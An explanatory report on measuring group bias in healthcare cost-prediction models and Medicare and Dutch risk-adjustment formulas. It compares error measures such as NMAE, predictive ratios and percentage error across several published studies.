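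### Equal error, unequal predictions

Suppose that costs in two groups follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. This is a standard skewed curve on which small costs are common and large ones increasingly rare. A model predicts the same cost c for everyone in a group. Any error y − c has an absolute value equal to (y − c) plus twice the amount, if any, by which y falls short of c. The average of y − c is 1 − c, and the average shortfall works out at c − 1 + e^(−c). Adding the first to twice the second gives:

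average absolute error = c − 1 + 2e^(−c)

Because the average cost is 1, this is also the NMAE. Predicting the true average of 1 gives an NMAE of 0.736 (2/e), and so does predicting 0.415. If the model predicts 1 for one group and 0.415 for the other, an auditor would find the same NMAE in both, even though the predictive ratios are 1 and 0.415.

The error is smallest at the median, 0.693 here, and rises on either side of it, so almost every NMAE value corresponds to two different predictions. The table converts some of these into dollars for a group whose average cost is $6,000.

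| Prediction as a share of average cost | NMAE | Net compensation per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −$6,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | −$4,500 |
| 0.415 | 0.74 | −$3,510 |
| 0.693 | 0.69 | −$1,841 |
| 1 | 0.74 | $0 |
| 1.22 | 0.81 | +$1,320 |

The problem remains when a model gives people different predictions, as real models do. Suppose that each person has their own expected cost m, that their actual cost is exponentially distributed with mean m, and that the model predicts k × m for each person. Each person's average absolute error is then m × (k − 1 + 2e^(−k)). Adding this up over the group and dividing by total cost cancels the m's, so the NMAE is k − 1 + 2e^(−k), the same formula as when everyone gets the same prediction. A model that ranks everyone perfectly but predicts only 41.5% of their expected cost therefore gets the same NMAE as a model that predicts each person's expected cost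 exactly.

The formula also shows how a model could score better than other models without any more information about patients. Multiplying perfect predictions by 0.693 lowers the NMAE by about 6%, from 0.736 to 0.693, but makes total predicted costs 31% lower than total actual costs.

A fair objection is that the example lets the model predict the wrong total. If the developer had matched the total, the model could not underpredict one group without overpredicting another. When two groups of equal size each have exponential costs averaging 1, and the predictions must average 1 across both, equal NMAE does imply that both predictive ratios are 1. If the model predicts 0.8 for women and 1.2 for men, the NMAE is about 0.70 for women and 0.80 for men, and the auditor sees a gap.

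The model underpredicts women's costs by 20%, yet by NMAE it looks more accurate for women than for men. An auditor who treats a higher NMAE as a sign of a disadvantaged group would worry about the men, even though a health plan would receive 20% too much for them.

The objection also holds only if the two groups' costs have the same average and the same distribution shape. Women's and men's costs don't, and children's certainly differ from those of people in their sixties. Otherwise, there can be a shortfall despite equal NMAE and a correct total, as with the six invented patients. Matching the total therefore rules out only some of the errors that equal NMAE can miss, and Sahu and colleagues don't report matching it.

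None of this is evidence that the Large Medical Model underpredicts women's costs, or anyone else's. The published figures simply can't settle it.

### Which average goes under the error

The choice of denominator matters more the further apart the groups' average costs are. Take two groups of equal size, one cheap and one expensive:

| | Lower-cost group | Higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $3,000 | $12,000 |
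| MAE | $2,400 | $9,600 |
| NMAE, group's own average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| NMAE, everyone's average ($7,500) | 0.32 | 1.28 |

The error in dollars is four times as large for someone in the higher-cost group, and dividing both groups' errors by the same average doesn't change that ratio.

Sahu and colleagues probably divided each group's error by that group's own average cost. If they had divided by the overall average of $6,097, an NMAE between 0.77 and 0.81 would mean an average error of roughly $4,700 to $4,900 in every age group. Children usually cost less than adults, and if they averaged under $4,700, the model would have done worse for them than predicting zero for every child. That is possible, but it would be odd in a model that does so well overall. It would be even odder for the dollar error to be nearly the same at every age.

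If that reading is right, the similar figures across age groups mean that the errors grow in proportion to costs. Whether this counts as equal treatment depends on how the model is used. A researcher who wants to know if the model has learned as much about older adults as about teenagers would reasonably divide each group's error by its average cost, since otherwise the more expensive group nearly always looks worse. A plan that takes on the financial risk cares about the error in dollars. If a payment formula underpredicts both groups in the table by 10%, the plan loses $300 a year on each person in the lower-cost group and $1,200 on each person in the higher-cost group, so it has much more reason to avoid the second group.

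Dividing by the group's own average also does not adjust for how hard each group is to predict. In a group with exponential costs averaging 1, predicting the median for everyone gives an NMAE of 0.69 without any information about individuals. In a second group, half the people cost nothing and the other half have exponential costs averaging 2. The average is again 1, but no single prediction for everyone can get the NMAE below 1.00. A model that scores 0.80 in both groups therefore beats the best constant prediction in the second group but does worse than it in the first. An auditor could allow for this with one more line of code, by comparing the model's error in each group with the error from predicting that group's median. Sahu and colleagues report no such baseline.

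### Women and men within each age band

Absolute errors can't cancel the way signed errors do, so an audit based on NMAE has one advantage over an audit of broad predictive ratios. When the denominator is the group's own average, a large group's NMAE is the average of its parts' NMAEs, weighted by each part's spending, so a very high value in one part raises the NMAE of the whole group.

It may not show up by much. Suppose that women aged 25 to 34 have an NMAE of 0.95 and account for a tenth of all women's spending. An NMAE of 0.76 for the other women is enough to bring the figure for all women down to 0.78. In the age band, suppose that women account for 60% of spending and that the men's NMAE is 0.60. The figure for the band is then:

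0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81

Both results fall within the ranges that Sahu and colleagues report, with a gap of 0.35 between young women and young men. These numbers are invented, but it makes sense to check women in this age range because one vendor's model in the 2016 study underpredicted the costs of women between 25 and 34 by about a fifth. A table with one row for each combination of age band and gender would show whether the Large Medical Model has a similar gap.

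Race and income would be harder to add because insurers' records often lack them. Sahu and colleagues did have some ethnicity data, though. They also tested how well the model predicts chronic diseases in patients with commercial insurance or Medicare, and they describe that sample by age, gender and seven ethnic categories. The ethnicity data may have come only with the Medicare records, in which case they could not have used it for the cost test, but they don't discuss this.

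### What the result supports

The check is useful because it puts groups with very different spending on one scale and takes little work once a developer has the predictions. It would also catch some serious failures. If a model had learned little about a group, perhaps because few of its members were in the training data, its errors for that group would probably be larger relative to cost, which would raise the group's NMAE.

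The check would also catch extreme overprediction. A group's predictive ratio can differ from 1 by no more than its NMAE, so a ratio above 2 means an NMAE above 1. CDPS, the Medicaid model in the 2016 comparison, predicted more than twice the actual cost of children with commercial insurance, so its NMAE for children must have been above 1.1. If Sahu and colleagues divided by each group's own average, their figures rule out an error of that size for every age group they tested. They do not rule out smaller errors that would still matter a great deal. In the same comparison, CRG's predictions for men aged 19 to 44 were 26% too low, which is well within what an NMAE of 0.78 allows.

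Among 50,000 commercially insured people in 2018, the typical size of the model's error, probably relative to each group's average cost, was about the same for women as for men and varied little with age. The audit doesn't establish that the model predicts the right amount for any of these groups, which is what most people would take "no significant bias" to mean.

The difference is important for the uses GenHealth.ai intends. Sahu and colleagues propose the model for underwriting and for stop-loss insurance, which covers an employer when its workers' medical bills exceed a set limit. In both, a group pays too little if the model underpredicts its costs and too much if the model overpredicts them. They also suggest using the model to find patients who will need a lot of care, which depends on how well it ranks people. They report an AUC of 0.86 for separating the most expensive 1% of people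 from the rest, meaning that a randomly chosen person from the top 1% gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen other person 86% of the time. They don't break that figure down by gender or age. Even a perfect ranking by cost might miss people who are ill but get little treatment, since recorded costs also reflect prices and access to care, as *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out.

The company has since used the model for other purposes. Its press release *GenHealth.ai Unveils Large Medical Model* announced software for analysing the health of whole populations and for automating prior authorization, in which an insurer approves a treatment before paying for it. In HME News' *As CMS turns to AI, GenHealth.ai says it’s built for what’s next*, Sahu later described the model as a foundation for automating administrative tasks. An audit of cost error has little bearing on whether software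 handles requests from women and men equally well, but it is more relevant to a public dataset of 50 million patients that GenHealth says it built with the model. The company invites users to ask a chatbot how spending is distributed across those patients. If the model generated any of the costs, an error in a group's average could appear in the chatbot's answers.

Other researchers have considered the direction of error. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) predicts annual costs from the claims of about 111,000 Medicare patients in Utah and reports overpayments and underpayments separately. Hileman and Steele call predictive ratios an "important counter-balance" to R-squared and MAE. Hileman reviewed the Large Medical Model manuscript before publication, according to its acknowledgments.

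GenHealth.ai could fill most of the gap without running the model again. It already has predicted and actual costs for each of the 50,000 people, and could calculate the predictive ratios by averaging both for women and men in every age band. The simulations also allow a check that an ordinary regression does not. If the 64 simulated futures are realistic, a patient's actual cost should exceed all of them only about once in 65 times, or 1.5% of the time. If that happened to 5% of the women in some age band, the model would be missing expensive outcomes for them.

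## Machine-learning models trained on insurance claims

Four studies of machine-learning models, published from 2019 to 2026, between them broke down results by age and sex, neighbourhood, severity of illness, and type of insurance. The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of error measure, because a model can be equally accurate for women and men and still greatly underestimate costs for people who are ill.

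### Predictive ratios by age and sex

In *Medical Concept Representation Learning from Claims Data*, Zhong, Fairless and colleagues (2019) predicted the 2016 costs of 441,271 members of a regional US health plan from their 2015 claims. They used a method from language processing that treats each patient's record as a document and each billing code as a word, then reduces the record to 100 numbers, called an embedding. The algorithm picks numbers that help predict which codes are in the record, so patients with similar histories get similar embeddings. Zhong and colleagues then predicted costs from the embeddings with gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by earlier trees.

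They compared this model with two others. One also used gradient boosting, but on 21 features they chose by hand, including age, sex and the previous year's cost. The other was a commercial formula that adds up weights for age, sex and about 150 medical and drug markers.

On the 132,382 people in the test set, the embedding model had an R-squared of 0.54 and an NMAE (normalized by everyone's average cost) of 0.73. The 21-feature model did about as well, with 0.52 and 0.72. The commercial model did badly, with 0.04 and 1.07. The table gives predictive ratios for some of the 42 age-sex groups.

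| Age | Males: commercial | Males: 21 features | Males: embeddings | Females: commercial | Females: 21 features | Females: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.86 |
| 1–2 | 0.82 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| 4–9 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 24–29 | 0.64 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 44–49 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
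| 59–64 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 69–74 | 1.89 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 2.38 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| 79–84 | 2.30 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.06 | 1.30 |
| Over 84 | 2.39 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 2.85 | 1.04 | 1.28 |

Zhong and colleagues note that the embedding model overestimates costs for older people, especially women, and underestimates them for children up to age 2. The overestimate is between 21% and 30% for women over 69. The underestimate is about 15% for children in the youngest age band but under 4% in the next.

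The embedding model's predictions are 11% to 13% too low for men aged 54 to 69, which the paper does not mention. This error affects more people, since there are 49,341 of these men, about twice the number of men and women over 69 combined.

Both new models fit better than the commercial model overall and across the groups. The commercial model's predictions are within 10% of actual cost in only 2 of the 42 groups, compared with 24 for the embedding model and 30 for the 21-feature model. Between the two new models, better overall fit does not reliably mean better fit for each group. The embedding model has a slightly higher R-squared but much larger errors for older women, while the 21-feature model does worse for children aged 4 to 14, whose costs it overpredicts by 24% to 41%.

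The errors among older people most likely arise because the embedding model doesn't use age as an input. Zhong and colleagues describe its only inputs as embeddings built from diagnosis, procedure and drug codes. But including age and sex doesn't guarantee correct averages either, as the 21-feature model's predictions for children show. The regression that Hileman and Steele used for recalibration forces the errors in each age-sex group to cancel out, but boosted trees don't. They split people by age only where this reduces the total error enough, and young children's costs are so low that even a 40% error adds very little to the total.

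These ratios probably make the two new models look better than they are, because Zhong and colleagues calculated them on all 441,271 people, 70% of whom were in the training data. The commercial model didn't have this advantage. The test may also have been unfair to it for the oldest members: if Medicare paid for much of their care, the plan's records would contain only part of the cost. Zhong and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

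### Neighbourhoods

Irvin and colleagues tested whether gradient boosting predicts costs better than linear regression, and whether neighbourhood data improve the predictions. They matched each member's ZIP code to 17 census figures, such as median income, unemployment and racial make-up. Gradient boosting raised R-squared from 0.327 to 0.388 and cut the MAE from $6,992 to $6,637. Adding the census figures to the boosted model changed almost nothing, with R-squared falling to 0.387 and the MAE falling by $3.

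The census figures made a real difference to some groups, even though they look useless by those measures. Each row below covers members in the worst-ranked tenth of ZIP codes on one indicator. Irvin and colleagues first rescaled the predictions so that the total was right. The table inverts their ratios, so a value below 1 means underprediction.

| ZIP codes with the most… | Members | Ratio, without census figures | Net compensation, without | Ratio, with census figures | Net compensation, with |
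|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without insurance | 13,656 | 0.94 | −$516 | 1.01 | +$83 |
| Income inequality | 16,155 | 0.95 | −$312 | 0.98 | −$126 |
| Families at 75–99% of the poverty line | 7,194 | 0.95 | −$467 | 0.99 | −$94 |
| Families on food stamps | 9,009 | 0.97 | −$247 | 1.00 | +$39 |
| Unemployment | 10,278 | 1.04 | +$289 | 1.04 | +$316 |
| Families below half the poverty line | 7,932 | 1.04 | +$331 | 1.05 | +$510 |

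According to the abstract, the improvement is roughly $200 per person for areas with high poverty, inequality or lack of insurance. That is close to the $186 change for the inequality group, but it understates the $373 change for families just below the poverty line and the $599 change for areas with many uninsured people. In the areas with the deepest poverty, the census figures increased an existing overprediction.

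Irvin and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals with and without the census figures overlap in every group, but overlap is a poor test here because both calculations use the same people. Subtracting one model's net compensation from the other's cancels the actual costs, which are the noisy part, so the $599 is the difference between two sets of predictions. It is still uncertain how close either set comes to the group's true expected cost, since each figure for that group has a margin of error of about $370.

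A gap of this size barely affects R-squared, as was also true of the age and sex errors in the 2016 comparison. Removing the entire $516 shortfall in areas with many uninsured people would raise R-squared by about 0.006 percentage points.

The neighbourhood figures describe areas, so they can be wrong about individuals. Someone with private insurance and a steady job may live in a ZIP code where many people have neither. Privacy rules kept Irvin and colleagues from using each member's own income or education. They also calculated ratios and net compensation by age and sex, and published the results in the article's supplement.

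### Equal for women and men, unequal for the sick

Neither of these studies compares healthy people with sick ones, and an audit by sex can miss that difference completely. The table below shows an invented model's results for 100 women and 100 men. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone within a healthy or sick group has the same cost and prediction. The NMAE uses each group's own average.

| Group | People | Mean actual cost | Mean predicted cost | NMAE | Predictive ratio | Net compensation |
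|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women | 90 | $2,500 | $5,000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | +$2,500 |
| Sick women | 10 | $52,500 | $30,000 | 0.43 | 0.57 | −$22,500 |
| **All women** | 100 | $7,500 | $7,500 | 0.60 | 1.00 | $0 |
| Healthy men | 90 | $2,000 | $4,000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | +$2,000 |
| Sick men | 10 | $42,000 | $24,000 | 0.43 | 0.57 | −$18,000 |
| **All men** | 100 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 0.60 | 1.00 | $0 |

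Women and men have the same NMAE and a predictive ratio of exactly 1, so even an auditor who checks the direction of error would find nothing wrong. But a plan paid the predicted amounts loses $22,500 on every sick woman and gains $2,500 on every healthy one.

Splitting people by health fixes this only if the auditor also checks whether the model predicts costs too high or too low for each group. By NMAE, the model is more than twice as accurate for the sick as for the healthy, because a $22,500 error on a sick person's large bill is a smaller fraction of the total than a $2,500 error on a healthy person's small bill.

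### Six levels of need

In *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models*, Morid and Sheng compare errors by severity of need. They use each year's claims to predict the next year's cost. Their records cover 111,000 Utah patients from 2015 to 2018, all of whom had at least two claims a year.

Morid and Sheng address a problem that mostly affects sick patients. Claims record the day of a service but don't link it to a particular visit, so when someone sees an oncologist, a physical therapist and a social worker on the same day, a model can't tell which codes belong together. Relatively healthy patients in the data averaged 1.75 providers per day of care, compared with 7.84 for disabled patients. Morid and Sheng's neural network therefore processes diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs in four separate channels and combines them only at the end.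 They compare it with a network that processes everything in one channel.

The six categories of need come from workshops at the US National Academy of Medicine. The errors in the table are average percentage errors per person.

| Category | Main criterion | Share of patients | One channel | Separate channels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively healthy | No chronic conditions | 11% | 31.3% | 28.9% | 8% |
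| Simple chronic | A few simpler conditions | 19% | 37.4% | 30.5% | 18% |
| Minor complex chronic | One or two complex conditions | 26% | 49.9% | 38.5% | 23% |
| Major complex chronic | More chronic conditions than that | 18% | 70.4% | 47.3% | 33% |
| Frail elderly | At least two signs of frailty | 17% | 93.2% | 67.4% | 28% |
| Disabled | Disability or kidney failure | 9% | 116.9% | 88.7% | 24% |

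The new model is better in every category, and the improvement is larger for the sicker groups than for the healthy one. But the differences between groups remain large. With one channel, the error for disabled patients was 3.7 times the error for relatively healthy patients, and with four it is still 3.1 times as large. The overall figures, 62.6% and 46.8%, don't show these differences.

Morid and Sheng motivate their work with evidence that Medicare underpays plans for patients with high needs. Their percentage errors don't distinguish predictions that are too high from those that are too low, so they can't show whether the model also underpays for these patients. Across all patients, the model with separate channels overpredicted costs by a total of $538 million for some and underpredicted them by $553 million for others, compared with $644 million and $686 million with one channel. Morid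 and Sheng add the two totals and call the result "net pay", but the net error is the difference, which is a shortfall of $15 million with separate channels. This small shortfall could still result from large overpayments for healthy patients nearly offsetting large underpayments for disabled ones, as in the invented table.

Sorting patients into the six categories takes medical expertise and long lists of codes, so Morid and Sheng also propose grouping patients by how complicated their records are. For each day with a claim, they multiply the number of codes by a measure of how mixed the codes are between diagnoses, procedures and drugs, then average the results over those days. When they split patients into fifths by this index, the new model's error rose from 32.3% in the simplest fifth to 66.6% in the most complicated. Almost any insurer could run this check, but it would count a seriously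 ill person who rarely sees a doctor as low-need, because that person's records are simple.

An auditor who groups people by severity of illness has to use records from before the year that the model predicts. Otherwise, someone who develops cancer during that year counts as sick from the start, and even a model that predicts as well as the earlier records allow would appear to underpredict the costs of the sick.

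### The trouble with percentage error

Morid and Sheng's measure looks like an NMAE but behaves very differently. With pᵢ for a person's predicted cost and yᵢ for the actual cost, the two formulas are:

per-person percentage error = (1/n) × Σ ( |pᵢ − yᵢ| / yᵢ )

NMAE = Σ |pᵢ − yᵢ| / Σ yᵢ

Averaging each person's percentage error, which is their error divided by their own cost, gives everyone equal weight. The NMAE instead divides the total error by the total cost. This weights each person's percentage error by their share of total cost, so expensive patients count for more.

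If a model predicts $1,000 too much for each of three patients who cost $100, $2,000 and $40,000, its percentage errors are 1,000%, 50% and 2.5%, which average 351%. The NMAE is 3,000 / 42,100, or about 7%. The $100 patient accounts for 95% of the average percentage error. If that patient had cost $50 and the prediction were still $1,000 too high, the average would be 684%, while the NMAE would barely change. For a patient who cost nothing, the percentage error is undefined because the formula divides by zero. The rule of at least two claims a year probably keeps most such patients out of Morid and Sheng's data, but nearly a fifth of the people in Irvin and colleagues' test set had no costs.

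Percentage error also favors low predictions, even more strongly than MAE does, because a prediction that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. The exponential curve used as an example for the Large Medical Model is an extreme case. It includes costs arbitrarily close to zero, so any prediction above zero has an infinite expected percentage error. The best prediction for everyone is then zero, which has an error of exactly 100%.

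For disabled patients, the one-channel model's error of 116.9% is worse than the benchmark of predicting zero for everyone, and the new model's 88.7% is only modestly better than that benchmark. An average error above 100% is possible only if the model predicted more than double the actual cost for some patients. The high error for this group therefore comes partly from overpredicting costs for disabled people who had an unexpectedly inexpensive year, whereas Morid and Sheng are concerned about underpayment.

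Errors measured in dollars are less sensitive than percentage errors to low-cost years. Morid and Sheng report that separate channels cut the mean absolute error for disabled patients from about $36,000 to $31,000, or 14%, while the percentage error fell by 24%.

### ReClaim, with more than 200 million people in its source data

The largest of the four models is ReClaim, which Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*. Its training data come from MarketScan, the same family of databases that Hileman and Steele used, with records of more than 200 million people. After exclusions, Ma and colleagues trained the model on the 2008 to 2022 records of about 118 million of them.

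Like the Large Medical Model, ReClaim predicts costs by simulating a patient's future one event at a time. It runs 20 simulations per person. Ma and colleagues state that the simulation draws each event with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it, so it doesn't leave out rare and expensive events. Random noise would lower ReClaim's R-squared by about three percentage points, by the same reasoning that gave roughly one point for the Large Medical Model, which runs 64 simulations.

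ReClaim also rounds spending to one significant digit, separately for each month and type of claim, so $2,400 becomes $2,000. The errors mostly cancel, and rounding lowers the total by only about 0.4% if the amounts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

Ma and colleagues compared ReClaim with a gradient boosting model that uses counts of each person's diagnoses and drugs along with the previous year's spending. They ran the comparison twice on people kept out of training.

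| Test period | Model | MAE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | Gradient boosting | $5,871 | 0.28 |
| Up to 2022 | ReClaim | $4,982 | 0.37 |
| From 2023 | Gradient boosting | $7,881 | 0.34 |
| From 2023 | ReClaim | $7,293 | 0.45 |

The second test is more convincing because neither model had any data from 2023 onwards, just as an insurer predicting next year's costs has no data from that year. ReClaim's advantage in MAE is smaller in this test, at 7.5% instead of 15.1%, but its advantage in R-squared is larger. The improvement in both measures suggests that ReClaim extracts more information from the records rather than just predicting lower costs. Ma and colleagues don't report average spending for either test, so these errors can't be converted into an NMAE and compared with the Large Medical Model's 0.78.

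Ma and colleagues break down some results by age and sex, but only for disease prediction. The AUC averages 0.76 for women and 0.75 for men. It peaks at 0.78 for people in their fifties and falls to 0.66 for those in their nineties.

These figures are not an audit of the spending predictions, because AUC measures only ranking and the disease results come from a different version of the model. Ma and colleagues gave ReClaim extra training on diseases before the disease test, but they used the version without that training to predict spending.

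The ReClaim paper compares the accuracy of spending predictions across types of claim and types of insurance. R-squared is highest for pharmacy costs and lowest for hospital stays, which are harder to foresee. The comparison by insurance uses the F1 score, which combines the share of people in a cost category that the model finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are correct. By this measure, ReClaim's lead over gradient boosting is larger for people on Medicaid than for those with commercial or Medicare supplemental insurance. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives spending error by age or sex.

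This gap matters because Ma and colleagues propose using the model to identify high-cost patients and allocate resources. In the test from 2023, ReClaim identified 45.5% of the people who later cost more than $30,000. If it missed more women than men, or more young people than old, an insurer that used it to offer extra care would reproduce that imbalance. A breakdown by age and sex would be easy to produce because the data include everyone's sex and year of birth. A breakdown by race would not be easy because MarketScan doesn't record race.

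The four studies differ widely in what they reveal about groups, and the one with the most data reveals the least about spending by age and sex:

| Study | People in the group results | Groups | Measure of cost error | Direction of error by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 441,271, including training data | 42 combinations of age and sex | Predictive ratio | Yes |
| Irvin and colleagues | 117,616 | Age, sex, 12 kinds of neighbourhood | Predictive ratio, net compensation | Yes |
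| Morid and Sheng | A fifth of about 111,000 | Six levels of need | Percentage error, MAE | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Drawn from 1 million | Types of claim and insurance | R-squared, F1 score | No |

*A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) presents Franklin, a model trained on the same data as the government's payment formula. The researchers measured its accuracy by the R-squared of the logarithm of cost, a rank correlation, and sensitivity and specificity. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of large bills, so a model that gets the average logarithm right usually predicts well below the average cost in dollars. Strong results on either measure would not show whether payments based on Franklin's predictions would cover the care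 of any particular group.

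## Health plan payment formulas in Medicare and the insurance marketplaces

The formulas that governments use to pay health plans are much simpler than these machine-learning models. Most are linear regressions, and a lot of money depends on them. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, covers more than half of people in Medicare and costs over $450 billion a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025).

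If a formula has a separate amount for each combination of age band and sex, fitting it by least squares makes its predictions right on average for each group in the data used to fit it, even if the formula is wrong in other ways. An audit that checks only the average error for these groups in the same data will therefore find none.

### How a formula adds up a payment

A payment formula starts with an amount for the person's age and sex group, such as women aged 70 to 74, and adds an amount for each diagnosed illness it covers. US formulas sort diagnosis codes into hierarchical condition categories (HCCs). The categories are hierarchical because, when a person has two related conditions, the formula counts only the more serious one.

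The *2027 advance notice* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, includes a version of Medicare's drug formula that expresses costs in units of $2,089.09. For people aged 65 and over who live outside institutions and don't have low-income status, Parkinson's disease has a factor of 0.548, or $1,145, and heart failure has a factor of 0.110, or $230. High blood pressure has a factor of 0.057, but it adds nothing for a person who also has heart failure. Someone with all three conditions therefore has a predicted cost about $1,375 higher than the amount for age and sex alone.

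The main Medicare Advantage formula for hospital and medical care uses least squares. Zink and Rose (2020) note in *Fair regression for health care spending* that the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act also use least squares, with separate formulas for infants and adults.

The Dutch formula uses more information, including age, sex, region, socioeconomic status, source of income, and signs of illness such as past prescriptions, diagnoses, medical equipment, home care and several years of high costs. In *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression*, Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar (2020) linked the formula to a national health survey. They found that the 2016 version still paid insurers an average of €494 a year too little for adults who rated their own health as fair or worse, and €156 too much for those who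 rated it good or very good.

### Why underpayment matters to patients

An insurer that loses money on a group would rather those people chose another plan. Dutch insurers can't turn them away or charge them more, and the law fixes the benefits. But insurers can still discourage them from enrolling through their choice of hospitals and doctors, which economists call selection via plan design. For example, a plan could leave out the best diabetes clinic in a city so that people with diabetes choose another plan.

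Using covered services to influence who enrolls works best when patients can predict their need for those services, because people only choose a plan for its diabetes clinic if they expect to need one. It is also most profitable when use of the service is associated with high spending on other care. Withagen-Koster and colleagues cite several studies that found insurers doing this in practice, including through their choice of which drugs and hospitals to cover. Zink and Rose cite research showing that insurers can identify the groups on which they lose money.

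### Why an audit by age and sex passes automatically

Least squares chooses the amounts in the formula to make the total squared error, Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)², as small as possible, where yᵢ is a person's actual cost and pᵢ the predicted cost. Let b be the amount for women aged 70 to 74. Raising b by a dollar raises the prediction by a dollar for each of these women and for nobody else, so the slope of the total squared error with respect to b is:

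−2 × Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ), summed over women aged 70 to 74

The slope is zero at the minimum, so the errors for these women add up to zero and their predictive ratio is 1, as in the regression that Hileman and Steele used for recalibration. The same holds for every other cell and for any group made up of whole cells, such as all women or everyone over 80.

Formulas usually leave out one age-gender cell and measure the others against it. The errors in the omitted cell still add up to zero if the formula has a constant term, because the constant makes the errors for the whole population add up to zero and the errors in each of the other cells already do.

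A formula will therefore always pass an audit of average signed error by age and sex on the data used to fit it, even if the rest of the formula is useless. Its absolute errors can still differ between groups. Suppose a formula predicts cost from sex alone, and two women cost $5,000 and $7,000 while two men cost nothing and $12,000. The formula predicts $6,000 for all four. The signed errors average zero for both sexes, but the mean absolute error is $1,000 for the women and $6,000 for the men.

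The guarantee also doesn't cover groups that the formula has no amount for. It covers people with a recognised diagnosis of diabetes, because diabetes has its own indicator, but not people with an illness that the formula ignores or people who feel ill and have no diagnosis. It can also fail for the combined group of people in overlapping categories. The Dutch formula has an amount for each of many drug-based categories, and a person can be in several at once. The errors add up to zero within each category, but the formula still overpays by an average of €15 for people in at least one category, because adding the categories together counts some people more than once.

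### Predictive ratios of exactly 1.000 in South Korea

*Comparison of diagnosis-based risk adjustment methods for episode-based costs* (Kim, Ock and colleagues, 2023) fitted five least-squares regression models to 145,792 hospital episodes from 2018, each made up of an admission and the related outpatient visits. The aim was to compare hospitals' efficiency fairly, and the models differed in how they accounted for patients' other illnesses. All five included sex and had a predictive ratio of 1.000 for both women and men.

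The five models' average adjusted R-squared, which accounts for the number of variables, ranged from 40.8% to 46.3%, and their MAE ranged from $1,099 to $1,168. An auditor looking only at the ratios by sex could not have told the best model from the worst, because those ratios were 1.000 in all five. The ratios by type of hospital and type of insurance were also 1.000 in every model because, like sex, both variables were in the regressions.

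The exception was age in one model, which used a Korean classification of hospital stays that accounts for complications. Its ratio was 0.976 for patients aged 60 and over and 1.105 for those aged 3 to 19. Kim and colleagues suggest that the classification has a built-in age grouping. Least squares with a free indicator for each of the audit's age groups could not have produced these ratios, so the model probably omitted some of the indicators.

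Kim and colleagues also split the episodes by actual cost. The cheapest tenth had ratios of 3.3 to 3.6, and the most expensive tenth had ratios of 0.62 to 0.66. Even a model that correctly predicted everyone's true expected cost would show the same pattern, because sorting by actual cost puts the unexpectedly cheap cases at one end and the unexpectedly expensive ones at the other.

### What breaks the guarantee

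The errors add up to zero only for the people whose data the regression used. In a new sample, chance alone moves the average error away from zero, more so in small cells than in large ones. Changes in prices and treatments can move it much further.

The people a formula is used to pay for may also differ from the people it was fitted to in ways it doesn't measure. CMS fits the Medicare Advantage formula to people in traditional Medicare, then uses it to pay for people in private plans. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2025), a report by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, concludes that this sets payments too high. People who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, and the plans record more diagnoses for them than traditional Medicare would. The formula can therefore have an average error of zero for women aged 70 to 74 in traditional Medicare and still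 pay the wrong amount for women of that age in private plans.

Limits on the amounts in the formula can also break the guarantee. When a regression gives a condition a negative amount, CMS sets it to zero. The slope of the squared error with respect to that amount is then no longer zero, and its sign shows that the formula overpredicts average costs for people with that condition. The age-sex cells stay balanced as long as least squares still sets their amounts without limits.

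In the drug formula for people new to Medicare, men aged 70 to 74, 75 to 79 and 80 to 84 without a history of disability, kidney failure or low income all have a factor of 0.619. Three separate estimates would be unlikely to match to three decimal places, so CMS presumably fitted one amount to all three bands. In that case, only the average across the three bands combined has to be right. If drug costs rise with age, the formula overpays for the youngest of these men and underpays for the oldest.

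The result also depends on minimising squared error. Minimising absolute error pulls each cell's predictions towards the median, and a regression on the logarithm of cost makes the errors in log cost average zero in each cell. Gamma regression, which statisticians often use for skewed costs, usually makes the errors average zero after each is divided by its prediction. None of these methods ensures that total predicted cost equals total actual cost in each cell.

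### Medicare's current formula

Medicare will pay private plans in 2027 with a formula it first used in 2024. The formula reflects 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending, according to the American Society for Health Care Engineering. CMS had proposed an update based on data from 2023 and 2024, but withdrew it after insurers and others objected, many of them to the timing. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* (2026) identifies the withdrawal as the main reason the final payment rates were higher than those first proposed.

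In its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), CMS concedes that a formula becomes less accurate as it ages. It still considers the current formula accurate, which it defines as having a predictive ratio between 0.90 and 1.10.

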